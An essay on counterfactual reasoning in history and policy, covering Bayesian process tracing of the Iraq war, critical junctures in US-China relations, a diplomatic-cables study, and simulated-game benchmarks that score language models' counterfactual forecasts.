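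Dawisha, who specialises in Iraqi politics, has little doubt that the United States would not have invaded if Iraq had given inspectors free rein and they had found it free of weapons of mass destruction. He imagines Tariq Aziz, who had managed Iraq's foreign affairs for two decades, cautioning Saddam, but explains that Aziz did not do so because questioning Saddam could lead to prison or worse. In Levy's terms, having Aziz speak up is a large rewrite, because he had a good reason to keep quiet. And if Butt is right that Washington wanted to crush a rival to restore its reputation for power, Saddam could not have saved himself even by being frank and cooperative.

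### Whether anyone can assign the numbers

The obvious objection to the table is that somebody made up the numbers. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, have done most to defend the use of such numbers. In a 2017 article in *Political Analysis*, they set out steps for explicit Bayesian process tracing and applied them to several pieces of evidence about a tax reform in Chile. They treat a probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable person should hold given what she knows. This doesn't require repeated events, so it makes sense to ask for the probability of Rice's remark even though it happened only once.

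They also concede that scholars can't specify these probabilities unambiguously, but they claim that the method trains intuition and shows where two scholars disagree. Leffler and Butt, for example, might discover that they agree about every document and differ only in what they believed before opening the files. Or they might find that they differ over one remark, which they can then argue about.

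Critics think the method's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, because the figures look more exact than the judgements behind them, and a scholar who wants a particular answer can reach it by adjusting several small likelihoods without anyone noticing. Sherry Zaks, another political scientist, objects that the simple form of the rule treats one explanation as true and its rival as false, when often both could be true. In the literature on Iraq, for example, what Stieb calls the security school thinks Bush invaded to protect Americans from weapons and terrorists, and the hegemony school thinks he did so to preserve American dominance, but he could have wanted both.

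Choosing hypotheses that exclude one another partly answers the last objection. For example, whether Bush would have accepted a disarmed Saddam in October 2002 has a yes-or-no answer, whatever his motives. Scholars can address the objection about invented precision by trying a range of numbers. If the probability of Rice's remark was between 0.05 and 0.2 with the option live, and between 0.3 and 0.5 with it closed, the probability that it was live falls from 0.5 to between 0.09 and 0.4. The remark therefore lowers that probability throughout the range, though by an uncertain amount. When a conclusion flips within the range that reasonable people would accept, the evidence doesn't settle the question. Used this way, the arithmetic is worth doing, though few historians will want it in the main text.

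### Options that nobody took

Process tracing can do much to establish which options were open. Records may contain drafts, warnings and rejected plans, and Levy notes that they sometimes show what leaders meant to do if circumstances changed. He would also accept interviews with people who were there. Ferguson, who admits only options that someone recorded at the time, asked in the forum by Elman and colleagues whether the alternative was "to hold a séance". For Iraq, researchers can still interview participants, as Leffler did with former officials, although these people have reputations to protect.

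The records can't contain the result of an option that nobody chose. On 7 March 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the remaining work of disarmament would take months. Historians can establish that he said so, that several governments wanted to give him the time and that Bush refused. They can't learn from documents what would have happened between April and December if the inspections had continued. Levy says that a counterfactual leaves no trail of observations, so the researcher has to use theory to connect the antecedent to the consequent.

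Reasonable theories lead to different conclusions about those months. If the inspectors had gone on finding nothing, support for an invasion might have faded. Saddam might also have begun obstructing them as soon as the troops went home, leading to another crisis in 2004. The sanctions that had contained him were already losing support. Levy observes that sports analysts have an easier job because they can look up how often teams trailing by three points with five minutes left went on to win. No such record exists for dictators under inspection, so analysts have to rely on their theories, as Tetlock and Lebow's experts did when they judged the missile crisis.

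Harvey's book establishes what Gore, his likely advisers, the intelligence agencies and Saddam believed, which is about as much as anyone could learn about the starting point of a Gore presidency. Levy praises this work and notes that hardly anyone had thought to study the beliefs of Gore's advisers to find out how much Bush's beliefs mattered. Yet Harvey and Saunders can agree on nearly all of these facts and still disagree about the invasion. Harvey thinks leaders' commitments push them on to further steps, while Saunders thinks that whether a leader goes to war depends on the kind of war the leader has in mind.

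Counterfactual arguments may also favour causes that are easy to imagine changing. According to Elman and colleagues, the historian Francis Gavin warned that the method can draw scholars towards individuals and accidents for this reason. The Florida ballots are a tempting example. American military dominance after the Cold War probably mattered as much to the invasion, but its absence is harder to imagine.

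### Testing a policy before it fails

Policymakers, like historians, have incomplete evidence for their beliefs about causes, and they act on those beliefs. Andrew Bennett, the co-editor of *Process Tracing*, addressed this in a 2015 *Security Studies* article, *Using Process Tracing to Improve Policy Making*. He proposed extending the method from explaining past decisions to making new ones, while there is still time to change course. The article's subtitle calls the 2003 intervention in Iraq the "(negative) case", an example of what happens when a government doesn't reason this way.

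An official could have tested the weapons claim by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the evidence. One was that Saddam was hiding stockpiles, and the other was that he had none and was hiding his weakness from Iran. The travel ban on scientists seemed damning in Washington, but both hypotheses predict it. If the probability of a ban was 0.9 with weapons and 0.8 without, the ban should have raised the odds that he had weapons from 1 to 1 to only 1.125 to 1, a probability of 0.53. The missing records of destruction were almost as ambiguous. Analysts who asked only whether the evidence fitted the first hypothesis could collect a lot of it without learning much about whether the weapons existed.

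The inspections of late 2002 and early 2003 were a better test, because the two hypotheses predicted different findings. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure of the stockpiles, which are odds of 9 to 1, and that inspectors who visited the suspected sites for several months would miss real stockpiles one time in five and find nothing if there were none. After they found none, the odds should have fallen to 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to 1, and the official's confidence to about 64 percent. That would still have justified concern. The months Blix wanted would also have looked valuable, since another equally thorough round with no result would have lowered the figure to about 26 percent.

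This works only if the official decides beforehand what would count as evidence against her view. If she believes that Saddam could hide anything from anyone, she will put the chance of finding nothing at nearly 1 under both hypotheses, and an empty search can't change her mind. Asking her for a number before the inspectors leave for Iraq exposes this and gives colleagues an estimate to hold her to. But the method is no help if the president doesn't ask for one. According to Stieb, CIA director George Tenet recalled that senior officials seemed uninterested in the details of Iraq's weapons programmes, and he concluded from this that the weapons were not their main reason for war.

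Evidence about an opponent is also less reliable than evidence in an archive, because the opponent may have produced it to mislead. Saddam wanted Iran to see signs of weapons, and American analysts saw them too. An official therefore has to ask how likely each sign would be if someone wanted her to see it. The likelihood ratio for such signs is usually close to 1, meaning they are about as likely to appear whether or not the weapons exist.

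The same reasoning applies after a policy has begun. Powell had said in August 2002 that an invasion would bring civil disorder, while other officials expected an easy transition to democracy. By the middle of April 2003, looters were emptying ministries in Baghdad and there was no Iraqi government to stop them. It was too late to avoid the invasion, but the looting was evidence that Powell's account of Iraq was more accurate. That evidence came more than a month before the coalition disbanded the Iraqi army in late May, which left hundreds of thousands of armed men without work.

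## United States and China: testing claimed turning points

After the Cold War, American governments expanded trade with China and encouraged it to join international institutions, a policy they called engagement. President Bill Clinton believed that a freer economy would at least hasten political reform. China's economy grew from about 7 percent of America's in 1990 to about 70 percent three decades later, but its government became more authoritarian under Xi Jinping, and by 2021 politicians of both American parties regarded it as a rival. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock 2021) lists decisions that critics blame for this, including George H. W. Bush's conciliatory response to the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, Clinton's decision to send aircraft carriers to the Taiwan Strait in 1996, and American support for China's entry into the World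 Trade Organization. Critics who blame one of these decisions are treating it as what political scientists call a critical juncture.

### Short periods with long legacies

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. The period has to be short compared with what follows it, so ten years could be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the next year. Choices also have to matter more during the juncture than before or after it, because the decisions people make then restrict later ones.

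A juncture is critical only for a particular outcome. A crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its courts unchanged, so anyone who calls 1989 a turning point should say whether it was one for China's politics, its trade or the risk of war over Taiwan.

Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. A slowly growing cause can have a sudden effect when it passes some threshold, but the probability of the effect was rising all along, and there was no brief period when anyone had an unusual chance to alter it. If the two countries became rivals mainly because China's economy caught up with America's, their relations deteriorated in this way, and there may have been no single decision that made the rivalry unavoidable.

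A period can be a critical juncture even if the old order survives, as long as several outcomes were possible. The Cuban missile crisis would qualify on Sherwin's view of it, though the Cold War continued afterwards. Capoccia and Kelemen think scholars who ignore these near misses get weaker results, since anyone who studies only the crises that destroyed a democracy can't tell what saved the others. Capoccia had compared European democracies that collapsed between the wars with others whose leaders' decisions helped prevent collapse.

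### How critical was it?

Two historians may each make a good case for a different moment. To compare their claims, Capoccia and Kelemen use two quantities, which they call the probability jump and temporal leverage, and suggest one way of combining them:

C = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time between its end and the outcome. A juncture scores higher if it makes the outcome much more likely, brings it close to certainty and is short compared with the time that follows.

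Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is the historian Henry Turner's study of January 1933. Turner argues that Germany could no longer return to full democracy by then but could still have had a military government, and that about a dozen men, all free to choose, decided the outcome by putting Hitler in power. Capoccia and Kelemen compare that one month with the twelve years (144 months) of the regime that followed. They give no probabilities. If the month raised the chance of a Nazi regime from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, its score would be 0.7 ÷ 1.105 × 4.97, or about 3.1. A month that raised the chance from 0.9 to 0.95 would score only about 0.24.

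Capoccia and Kelemen want to clarify what historians are already arguing about, rather than have them calculate such scores, and their example from European law uses no numbers. In the 1950s, a low-level German customs official suggested what became Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. The governments that signed the treaty did not foresee that the resulting cases would help turn a set of treaties into something like a constitution. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides national law. These rulings are far more famous than the article, but Capoccia and Kelemen consider them less critical. Unlike the article, the rulings were streetcars in McGeorge Bundy's sense, because the court had a constant motive to extend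 its power and a steady supply of cases. If it had not made them then, it might well have made them later.

As a test of avoidability, the formula has the same flaw as inevitability curves, because it reflects what people were likely to do rather than what they could have done. If everyone expects a dam keeper to leave the spillway shut, and he does, the probability of a flood doesn't rise, so the formula gives his decision a score of zero even though it may have been the last chance to prevent the flood.

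### Judging a moment by its results

In practice, scholars usually find critical junctures by starting from a big change and tracing it back to its origin. In *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, Collier and Munck (2017) build this into their definition of a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation that leaves an enduring legacy. Under this definition, scholars can't call every dramatic event a critical juncture. For instance, Collier found in his research on trade unions and politics in Latin America that the Great Depression had not directly contributed to the changes he was studying.

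But the rule excludes near misses, so it selects cases with hindsight. If the evidence includes only moments that led to lasting change, lasting change will always appear to follow.

The rule also makes recent events very hard to judge. In *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options*, Boas (2017) describes how the political scientist Kenneth Roberts tried to identify the legacy of the free-market reforms that followed Latin America's 1982 debt crisis. In 2002 Roberts concluded that parties based on class had given way to politics organised around individual politicians and patronage. Over the next few years, left-wing parties that appealed to class won power in much of the region. His revised account, a 2014 book, described several countries' party systems as unstable. A year later, elections in Argentina and Venezuela suggested to Boas that these systems might be settling down. Collier's study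 appeared some seventy years after the events it began with, and Boas thinks that an attempt in the 1940s or 1950s would have got most countries wrong.

By that standard, it is too early to say which events after 1989 were critical for relations between the United States and China. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition doesn't require waiting, because it depends on what choices could have changed at the time. But it doesn't provide a way to find out whether they could have changed anything.

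### Four changed pasts

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock proposed a way to find out what experts believe about claimed turning points. Tetlock had earlier measured how experts judged the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody could check their counterfactuals directly. The three therefore asked how much a change in the past would alter an analyst's view of the present and forecasts of the future. They call this a "silver standard" because no gold standard exists for judging counterfactuals.

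The researchers interviewed 15 experts on relations between the two countries and read the work of many others. They sorted the opinions into four schools of thought, based on whether they saw China's intentions as aggressive and its capabilities as strong. They wrote an 800-word essay on each school and cut it to an 80-word gist. They then estimated that the school most worried about China would put the probability that it is "more aggressive" at 80 percent, and the least worried school at 30 percent.

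They then estimated the probability that each school would give to five futures:

- China lashes out militarily within ten years.
- China gains a huge technological lead over the United States.
- China's military becomes as strong as America's.
- China runs into unexpected economic trouble.
- The two countries cooperate to their mutual benefit.

The 20 baseline forecasts covered five futures for each of four schools. For military parity, the estimates ranged from 10 percent for the least worried school to 70 percent for the most worried.

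The interviewees had suggested the four changes to the past. In one, the United States presses Taiwan more consistently to strengthen its defences. In another, it takes a harder line when China and the Philippines dispute the Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea. In a third, it stays in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement it left in 2017 under Donald Trump. In the last, it never invades Afghanistan or Iraq, which leaves it free to turn to Asia earlier. Scoblic and colleagues revised each school's beliefs about China for each changed past and worked out 80 new forecasts.

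Almost every change the counterfactuals produced was within the margin of error of the original forecast, and no future that a school had considered likely became unlikely. In the counterfactual with better Taiwanese defences, the most worried school's forecast that China would lash out fell from 39 to 32 percent. In the one without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated likelihood that China would try to seize Taiwan fell by only 3 percentage points. Scoblic and colleagues conclude that several famous turning points may not have been turning points. They quote James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, who asked of America's China policy, "even if decisions were wrong, were they consequentially wrong?" and answered, "Not really."

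### How the network turns a past into a forecast

Scoblic and colleagues made these calculations with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain fact to the facts that depend on it. A table gives each fact's probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. In the pilot, past policy affects China's intentions and capabilities, which in turn affect the future.

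The small network below copies this arrangement. The 0.8 probability of aggressive intentions is the published estimate for the most worried school. The other numbers, including this school's 0.7 probability of strong capabilities, are invented and chosen to bring the result close to the published forecasts. For simplicity, the two beliefs are independent.

| Intentions | Capabilities | Chance that China lashes out |
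|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Strong | 0.50 |
| Aggressive | Weak | 0.35 |
| Defensive | Strong | 0.15 |
| Defensive | Weak | 0.10 |

To get the forecast, multiply each chance by the probability of its row and add up the results:

0.56 × 0.50 + 0.24 × 0.35 + 0.14 × 0.15 + 0.06 × 0.10 ≈ 0.39

Now suppose Taiwan had spent more on its defences. The school becomes less sure that China is aggressive (0.6 instead of 0.8) and slightly less impressed by its strength (0.65 instead of 0.7). The probabilities of the rows change, while the chances in the table stay the same:

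0.39 × 0.50 + 0.21 × 0.35 + 0.26 × 0.15 + 0.14 × 0.10 ≈ 0.32

In this example, a 20-point change in belief about China's intentions moves the forecast by only about 7 points, because even an aggressive China might not attack and a defensive one might. The chance of an attack is about 0.46 if China is aggressive and 0.14 if it is defensive, a gap of 0.32, so each point of belief about intentions moves the forecast by about a third of a point. Experts who reason in their heads probably overlook this step. A hawk may feel that a well-armed Taiwan would have made a decisive difference, even though her own beliefs imply a modest one.

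The arrows also matter because learning that Taiwan had spent more is different from making it spend more. If Taiwan arms itself mainly when China looks dangerous, learning that it had armed would be a reason to think China more aggressive. Suppose it arms with a probability of 0.7 when China is aggressive and 0.3 when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the news raises the school's probability that China is aggressive from 0.8 to about 0.90. An estimate of what a different American policy would have achieved has to leave out this inference and count only the effects of the spending. Scoblic and colleagues describe their method as updating on the news that history had gone differently, but their forecast fell, so they were evidently counting effects.

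### What the small changes mean

The network may also be missing an arrow from Taiwan's defences to the attack. In the published description, a changed past affects the future only by altering beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities. But the main argument for arming Taiwan is that it would make an invasion harder, and Beijing therefore less likely to try one, whatever its intentions. If better defences also cut every probability in the table by a quarter, the forecast in the example would fall to 24 percent instead of 32. The revisions to the schools' beliefs may already include this effect, but an arrow would have made it explicit.

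A 7-point reduction is not obviously small either. It removes nearly a fifth of the risk of a war that could involve two nuclear powers, and most governments would spend a lot to achieve that. Asking whether a likely future became unlikely is a poor test here because the attack was already unlikely in the starting forecast, at 39 percent. The pilot also changed only one past event at a time. Pressing Taiwan and staying in the trade agreement together might have reduced the risk more than either step alone.

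Scoblic and colleagues offer five explanations of their results. The first is that the method is worthless because nobody can put numbers on opinions like these. They reply that rough odds are still useful to policymakers, and that forecasting tournaments have shown that people can learn to give good ones. The second is that they misread the experts. When the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro writes that China "could soon use force" against Taiwan, a reader might take that to mean a 15 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. The same three people estimated the beliefs of all four schools, so the surprising agreement they found among the schools may come partly from the estimators' habits in choosing numbers. Scoblic and colleagues suggest working with the experts themselves and recruiting larger panels of readers.

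The third explanation is that they tested the wrong events, and that the 1996 standoff over Taiwan, China's entry into the World Trade Organization, the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade or Trump's trade war mattered more. They answer that if the events they chose were so unimportant, it is odd that experts argue about them. That is only partly convincing, since people can quarrel over a trade agreement because of its effect on trade. All four changes they tested also concern American decisions, so they can't show what a different Chinese leadership might have done. The authors acknowledge that their categories describe only Washington's side of the relationship.

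The fourth is that the model is right and the experts would reject it anyway, because they have not worked out what their own beliefs imply. Since the 1950s, psychologists have repeatedly found that simple statistical models can outperform expert judgement. It would be easy to show the experts the forecasts and see whether they accept them or change their beliefs, which is how Scoblic and colleagues would like policy debates to work.

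The last explanation is that the supposed turning points did not matter much. Scoblic and colleagues draw on two psychologists to explain why experts would still pay them so much attention. Daniel Kahneman found that people who imagine a different past tend to replace something abnormal with something normal, so a conspicuous blunder attracts them more than an ordinary cause that may have had more effect. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance suggests that people who have publicly taken a hawkish or dovish position prefer counterfactuals that justify it.

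The pilot gives most support to the fourth and fifth explanations as accounts of expert opinion. It gives good reason to ask anyone who blames a single decision how much their forecast would change if that decision had not been made. It is weak evidence about what would have happened, because four schools can agree on the effect of a policy and all be wrong. The paper describes the study as a pilot and its numbers as estimates of what experts believe.

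### Two million cables

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that officials at the time can't notice turning points better than experts do in retrospect, even though the officials see the options while they are still open. He imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it perfectly. Even this chronicler could not tell which events historians will consider important, because the historians' judgement will depend on later events.

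Risi et al. (2019) tested this in *Predicting History*, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09 percent, for the published record of American foreign policy. Risi et al. treated each cable as a stand-in for an event. They estimated how important the event had seemed at the time from 22 features of the cable, such as its secrecy, its urgency and whether the sender had marked it for the president or the secretary of state.

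The diplomats did recognize some important events. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned events as important as the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. When the researchers compared the chosen cables with an equal number of others, the score distinguished the two groups well. Across the whole collection, though, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to be chosen than the lowest-scoring ones.

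To imitate Danto's chronicler, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text and the historians' choices, and tested it on those from 1979. The historians chose 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979.

| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Correct | Chosen cables missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

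About 98 percent of the cables flagged by the diplomats' own signals were false alarms. The signals did carry information, since a cable that the historians would choose was about 43 times as likely to be flagged as one they would not. But there were about 1,900 unchosen cables for every chosen one, so the odds were still more than 40 to 1 against a flagged cable being one the historians would choose. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present".

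The model raised fewer false alarms but still missed five out of six chosen cables. Some of the false alarms were less serious than they look. Of the 173, 83 dealt with the same subjects as cables the model had got right, and the historians may have left them out because they needed only a sample. The misses are harder to excuse. One of the chosen cables that the model rated lowest was an unclassified administrative message reviewing a policy against employing gay people. Historians now value it as part of the history of gay rights, which the model could not have learned to expect from six years of earlier cables.

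The study has limits as a test of diplomats. Two historians chose the features and their weights, so the score is only a guess at what the senders thought, and the published record reflects what one group of historians wanted to show. The study also measured whether a document became historically important, which is a broader question than whether someone's choice could have changed a particular outcome.

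### Spotting a decision point as it happens

People trying to prevent a known danger have a somewhat easier task than Danto's chronicler, who has to guess what future historians will care about, including concerns that don't exist yet. An official who wants to avoid a war over Taiwan already knows which outcome she cares about, and has to judge only whether the decision in front of her affects it. That still requires predicting how events will unfold, but she can ignore most diplomatic cables.

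An official watching for decision points can also look for conditions that are identifiable without knowing the outcome. In *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, Soifer (2010) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which then push events in a particular direction. The loosening may be visible while it happens, for example when an alliance breaks up or a leader dies without an heir. A shock is a less reliable sign. Collier and Munck warn against confusing shocks with critical junctures, and cite the argument that the attacks of September 2001 were a shock, while the critical juncture was the rewriting of American security law after them. The official should therefore watch the weeks after a crisis, when lawyers and committees are drafting, at least as closely as the crisis itself.

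False alarms do little harm at this stage if someone checks them. The researchers who studied the cables thought a model could find more than 80 percent of the historic ones if it also flagged many others, leaving people to review a small share of the collection. A government could likewise keep a long list of possible decision points and examine each briefly. The pilot suggests a way to do this, in which an official forecasts the outcome under each option for every decision point and sees how far the forecasts differ. This avoids the flaw in the formula for critical junctures because it compares the options with each other. It also produces numerical forecasts that officials can check later, at least for the option the government takes.

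In 1996, for example, an adviser to the president could have estimated the chance of war over Taiwan within ten years if the carriers sailed and if they stayed away. If her estimates were 5 percent with the carriers and 4 percent without them, peace probably did not depend on sending them, however many cables about the decision were marked for the president. If they were 5 percent with the carriers and 15 percent without them, she would have had good reason to bring the decision to him before the ships left port.

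## Simulated histories: replaying a world to score the answer

A counterfactual about a simulated world has a right answer, because anyone can return to a saved point, change one thing, let the simulation run on and compare the results, as with a saved computer game. Real history can't be rerun, so an adviser who estimated the risk of war over Taiwan in 1996 with and without the carriers could later check only the forecast for the choice that was made. Researchers have begun to use simulated worlds to find out how often people and computer programs answer counterfactual questions correctly.

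### Counting the replays

One replay is not enough, because most simulations involve chance. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, research technologies, trade and fight. They point out that reloading or editing a saved game can change how the program uses its random numbers. Editing a treasury, for example, might change the result of an unrelated battle forty turns later. A researcher who compares one altered game with one unaltered game can't tell the effect of the change from luck.

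The solution is to replay the game many times under each option, with fresh random numbers each time, and count. This puts measured figures into the formula for avoidability, where historians have to supply the probabilities by argument:

S(o) = number of replays under option o in which E does not happen ÷ N

estimated A(t) = the largest S(o)

N is the number of replays for each option. The estimated avoidability of an outcome is the share of replays that escape it under the best option. Each share has a standard error, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true probability by chance alone:

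standard error = √(S × (1 − S) ÷ N)

Suppose a researcher saves a game at turn 100, when a strong neighbour threatens Rome, and wants to know whether the Romans can still avoid losing their capital by turn 130. She runs 100 replays for each option, with these invented results:

| What the Romans do at turn 100 | Replays in which the capital survives | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 40 | 0.40 | 0.049 |
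| Build walls | 55 | 0.55 | 0.050 |
| Seek an alliance | 70 | 0.70 | 0.046 |

The estimated avoidability is 0.70, and the true figure probably lies within two standard errors of that, between 0.61 and 0.79. The alliance scores 0.15 higher than the walls, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it is probably the better option. If she had run only 20 replays of each and got the same shares, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.15, and the alliance's lead might only have been luck. Halving the error takes four times as many replays.

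Choosing the best of many options also favours lucky ones. If ten options all have a true probability of 0.5 and she tries each 20 times, the highest score will be about 0.67 on average. She should therefore replay the winner with new random numbers and report the score from those replays.

The row in which the Romans carry on as before gives one point on an inevitability curve, since it reflects what everyone was likely to do. The researcher can draw the whole curve by replaying the game from successive turns, without asking any experts. The two versions of the curve will match, unlike those of the experts on the missile crisis, because every replay ends with the capital either lost or safe.

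The count can still mislead in two ways. After the change, the Romans go back to the program's usual rules of play, so an alliance that needed careful handling at turn 110 will look worse than it was. A researcher editing a saved game can also make changes that no player could, such as adding gold to a treasury from nowhere. This can show what effect the gold has, but not that anyone could have avoided the defeat, because the edit resembles one of David Lewis's small miracles more than a choice open to a player.

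### The FOCUS programme

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded FOCUS, the largest attempt to score counterfactuals this way. FOCUS dealt with questions about how history would have changed if a particular person or government had acted differently on a particular date. Its purpose was practical, because intelligence agencies make counterfactual judgements when they review their failures and conclude that their analysts would have done better with another method. According to IARPA's archived programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little research on which ways of making such judgements are accurate, and little evidence that the lessons organisations draw are usually right.

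Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, who took part after his work on the missile crisis, explained why the researchers chose the commercial game Civilization 5. Like the real world, the game is complex, depends on what happened earlier and contains randomness, but its data are complete. Teams might have to judge whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war, and they had to be careful about using knowledge of real countries because the game has its own logic. His group also used a much simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Tetlock said it was easy to understand until the researchers added noise, and then "all hell breaks loose".

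Several teams competed. Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* puts the value of that company's project alone, with four university partners, at $4.5 million. Given that funding, disappointingly little about the results seems to be public. IARPA's page says FOCUS helped analysts answer its question correctly but gives no figures, and the archived page refers readers to Google Scholar for publications.

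*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a poster on IARPA-funded work, probably reports a result from the programme. Teams of three trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and then spent twelve hours over six days answering 18 what-if questions. Each person first studied the background and what had happened, then drew up a causal model with at least five factors and made a forecast. The team discussed its disagreements before everyone revised their forecasts.

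The researchers compared ways of combining the three people's answers. Averaging everyone's earlier forecasts with their final ones helped most, reducing the error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to those who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes increased the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny and could be noise. If the second result holds up, the person who knows best what happened is not necessarily the best judge of what would have happened otherwise. That would matter to historians, who usually choose their authorities by how well they know what happened.

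### Forecasting a game from turn 60

The best-documented recent test is *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), whose forecasters are mainly language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It has computer-controlled civilisations play Freeciv and freezes each game at turn 60. The forecaster gets a report of tables, maps and recent events, and answers questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. In one of the eleven worlds, the Komi civilisation holds 19 cities at turn 60, while two of its four rivals have no territory left. One question asks how many cities the Komi will have at turn 240, and another whether they will have more than 25.

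Yes-or-no questions are scored with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores 0.3² = 0.09, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. For numerical questions, the forecaster gives five figures, from a low one that they think the result has a 10 percent chance of falling below to a high one with a 90 percent chance. The score measures how far this spread lies from the actual result. If all five figures are the same, the score is the distance between that figure and the result. Lee and colleagues then divide this score by a fixed range, which is 40 for cities, 60 for technologies and 2,000 for gold.

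This normalised error, averaged over nine models, rose from 0.134 at 30 turns ahead to 0.639 at 210 turns. On a question about cities, that means missing by about five at 30 turns and about 26 at 210. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about figures already in the report, so they weren't simply misreading it.

Part of this increase may come from the scoring. The ranges stay fixed while treasuries and empires grow, so a 10 percent mistake counts for more in a rich world late in the game than in a poor one at turn 90. The yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, and their error rose much less, from 0.205 at 30 turns to a peak of 0.287 at 150, before falling to 0.264 at 210. At the peak, the models still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question.

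Sudden shocks probably explain much of the trouble. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion paper, describes how a forecaster can do well by extending a trend and then fail when war, conquest or a change of regime breaks it. The Komi treasury grew steadily from 50 to 261 gold over the first 60 turns, and a ruler could easily have expected that growth to continue. By the last two dates, about half of all treasuries had fallen below a level that a model had given them only a 10 percent chance of falling below.

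### Changing the saved game

To test counterfactuals, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game at turn 60, made one change and let the game continue. In one test they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. The gold was a large change, since the richest civilisation in the Komi world had only 455 at the time. Each model forecast the future first without being told of the change and then after being told. The researchers scored both forecasts against the altered game, and the gain is how much closer the second forecast came.

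The average gain was positive for all nine models, between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold. Models given information about a change therefore tended to adjust their forecasts in a useful direction. This is a modest achievement, because the first forecast was about the world before the change.

Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo control on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the nine. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.169 without any condition, 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real change to a republic. The researchers reasonably conclude that the content of the change affected the score and the mere wording of the question did not. But the test gives no evidence that the model reasoned well about republics, and it would have scored better in that condition by answering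 50 percent every time.

This result is hard to reconcile with the gains. A republic may make a civilisation's future harder to predict, so that both forecasts did badly on the altered game and the informed one did less badly. Or Opus 4.5 may have overreacted where the nine did not. A control on one model can't show which explanation is right. Lee and colleagues call the interventions demonstrations and don't claim to have measured the models' causal skill.

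Li and colleagues designed a stricter test. From each suitable saved moment, they ran an unchanged game, a second unchanged game as a check, one with a real edit, and one with a placebo edit that should make little or no difference. They also replayed the future with new random numbers to measure how much of the variation was due to chance. They used 475 worlds, compared with eleven in ForecastBench-Sim, and eleven language models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

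They scored the predicted size of each effect, which they call capture, like this:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the actual effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit made a civilisation lose four cities, a forecast of ten lost cities scores 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, where they could see reports on every civilisation, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 on the size of effects. They also shifted their forecasts as much after a placebo edit as after a real one.

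So the models treated any change somebody mentioned as important. People may well do the same. Asking someone "what if X had not happened?" suggests that X mattered, and a placebo is a good way to find out how much that suggestion affects the answer. A historian could do this by asking colleagues about a few changes that almost certainly made no difference, mixed in with the one she cares about.

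Li and colleagues estimate that a forecaster who knew the complete state of the game and all its rules, but not the future random numbers, would reach a capture score of only about 0.39, because the rest of the difference between two single runs is luck. This is a good reason to predict how often an outcome occurs across many replays instead of the result of one. Lee and colleagues list that as future work, so their published scores still depend on a single run of each altered world.

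### How far ahead a counterfactual can reach

A long chain of steps is improbable because each step may fail. Fearon, whose argument Levy summarises, gives a different reason for distrusting distant counterfactuals. He used cellular automata, which are very simple artificial worlds made of cells. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is either on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours.

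Switching one cell in such a row can affect three cells after one step, 21 after ten steps, and 201 after a hundred. The first step or two are easy to work out from the rule. Later, the effects of the change interact with the rest of the row, and for many rules the only way to find out what happens is to run the whole simulation, even though the laws are perfectly regular.

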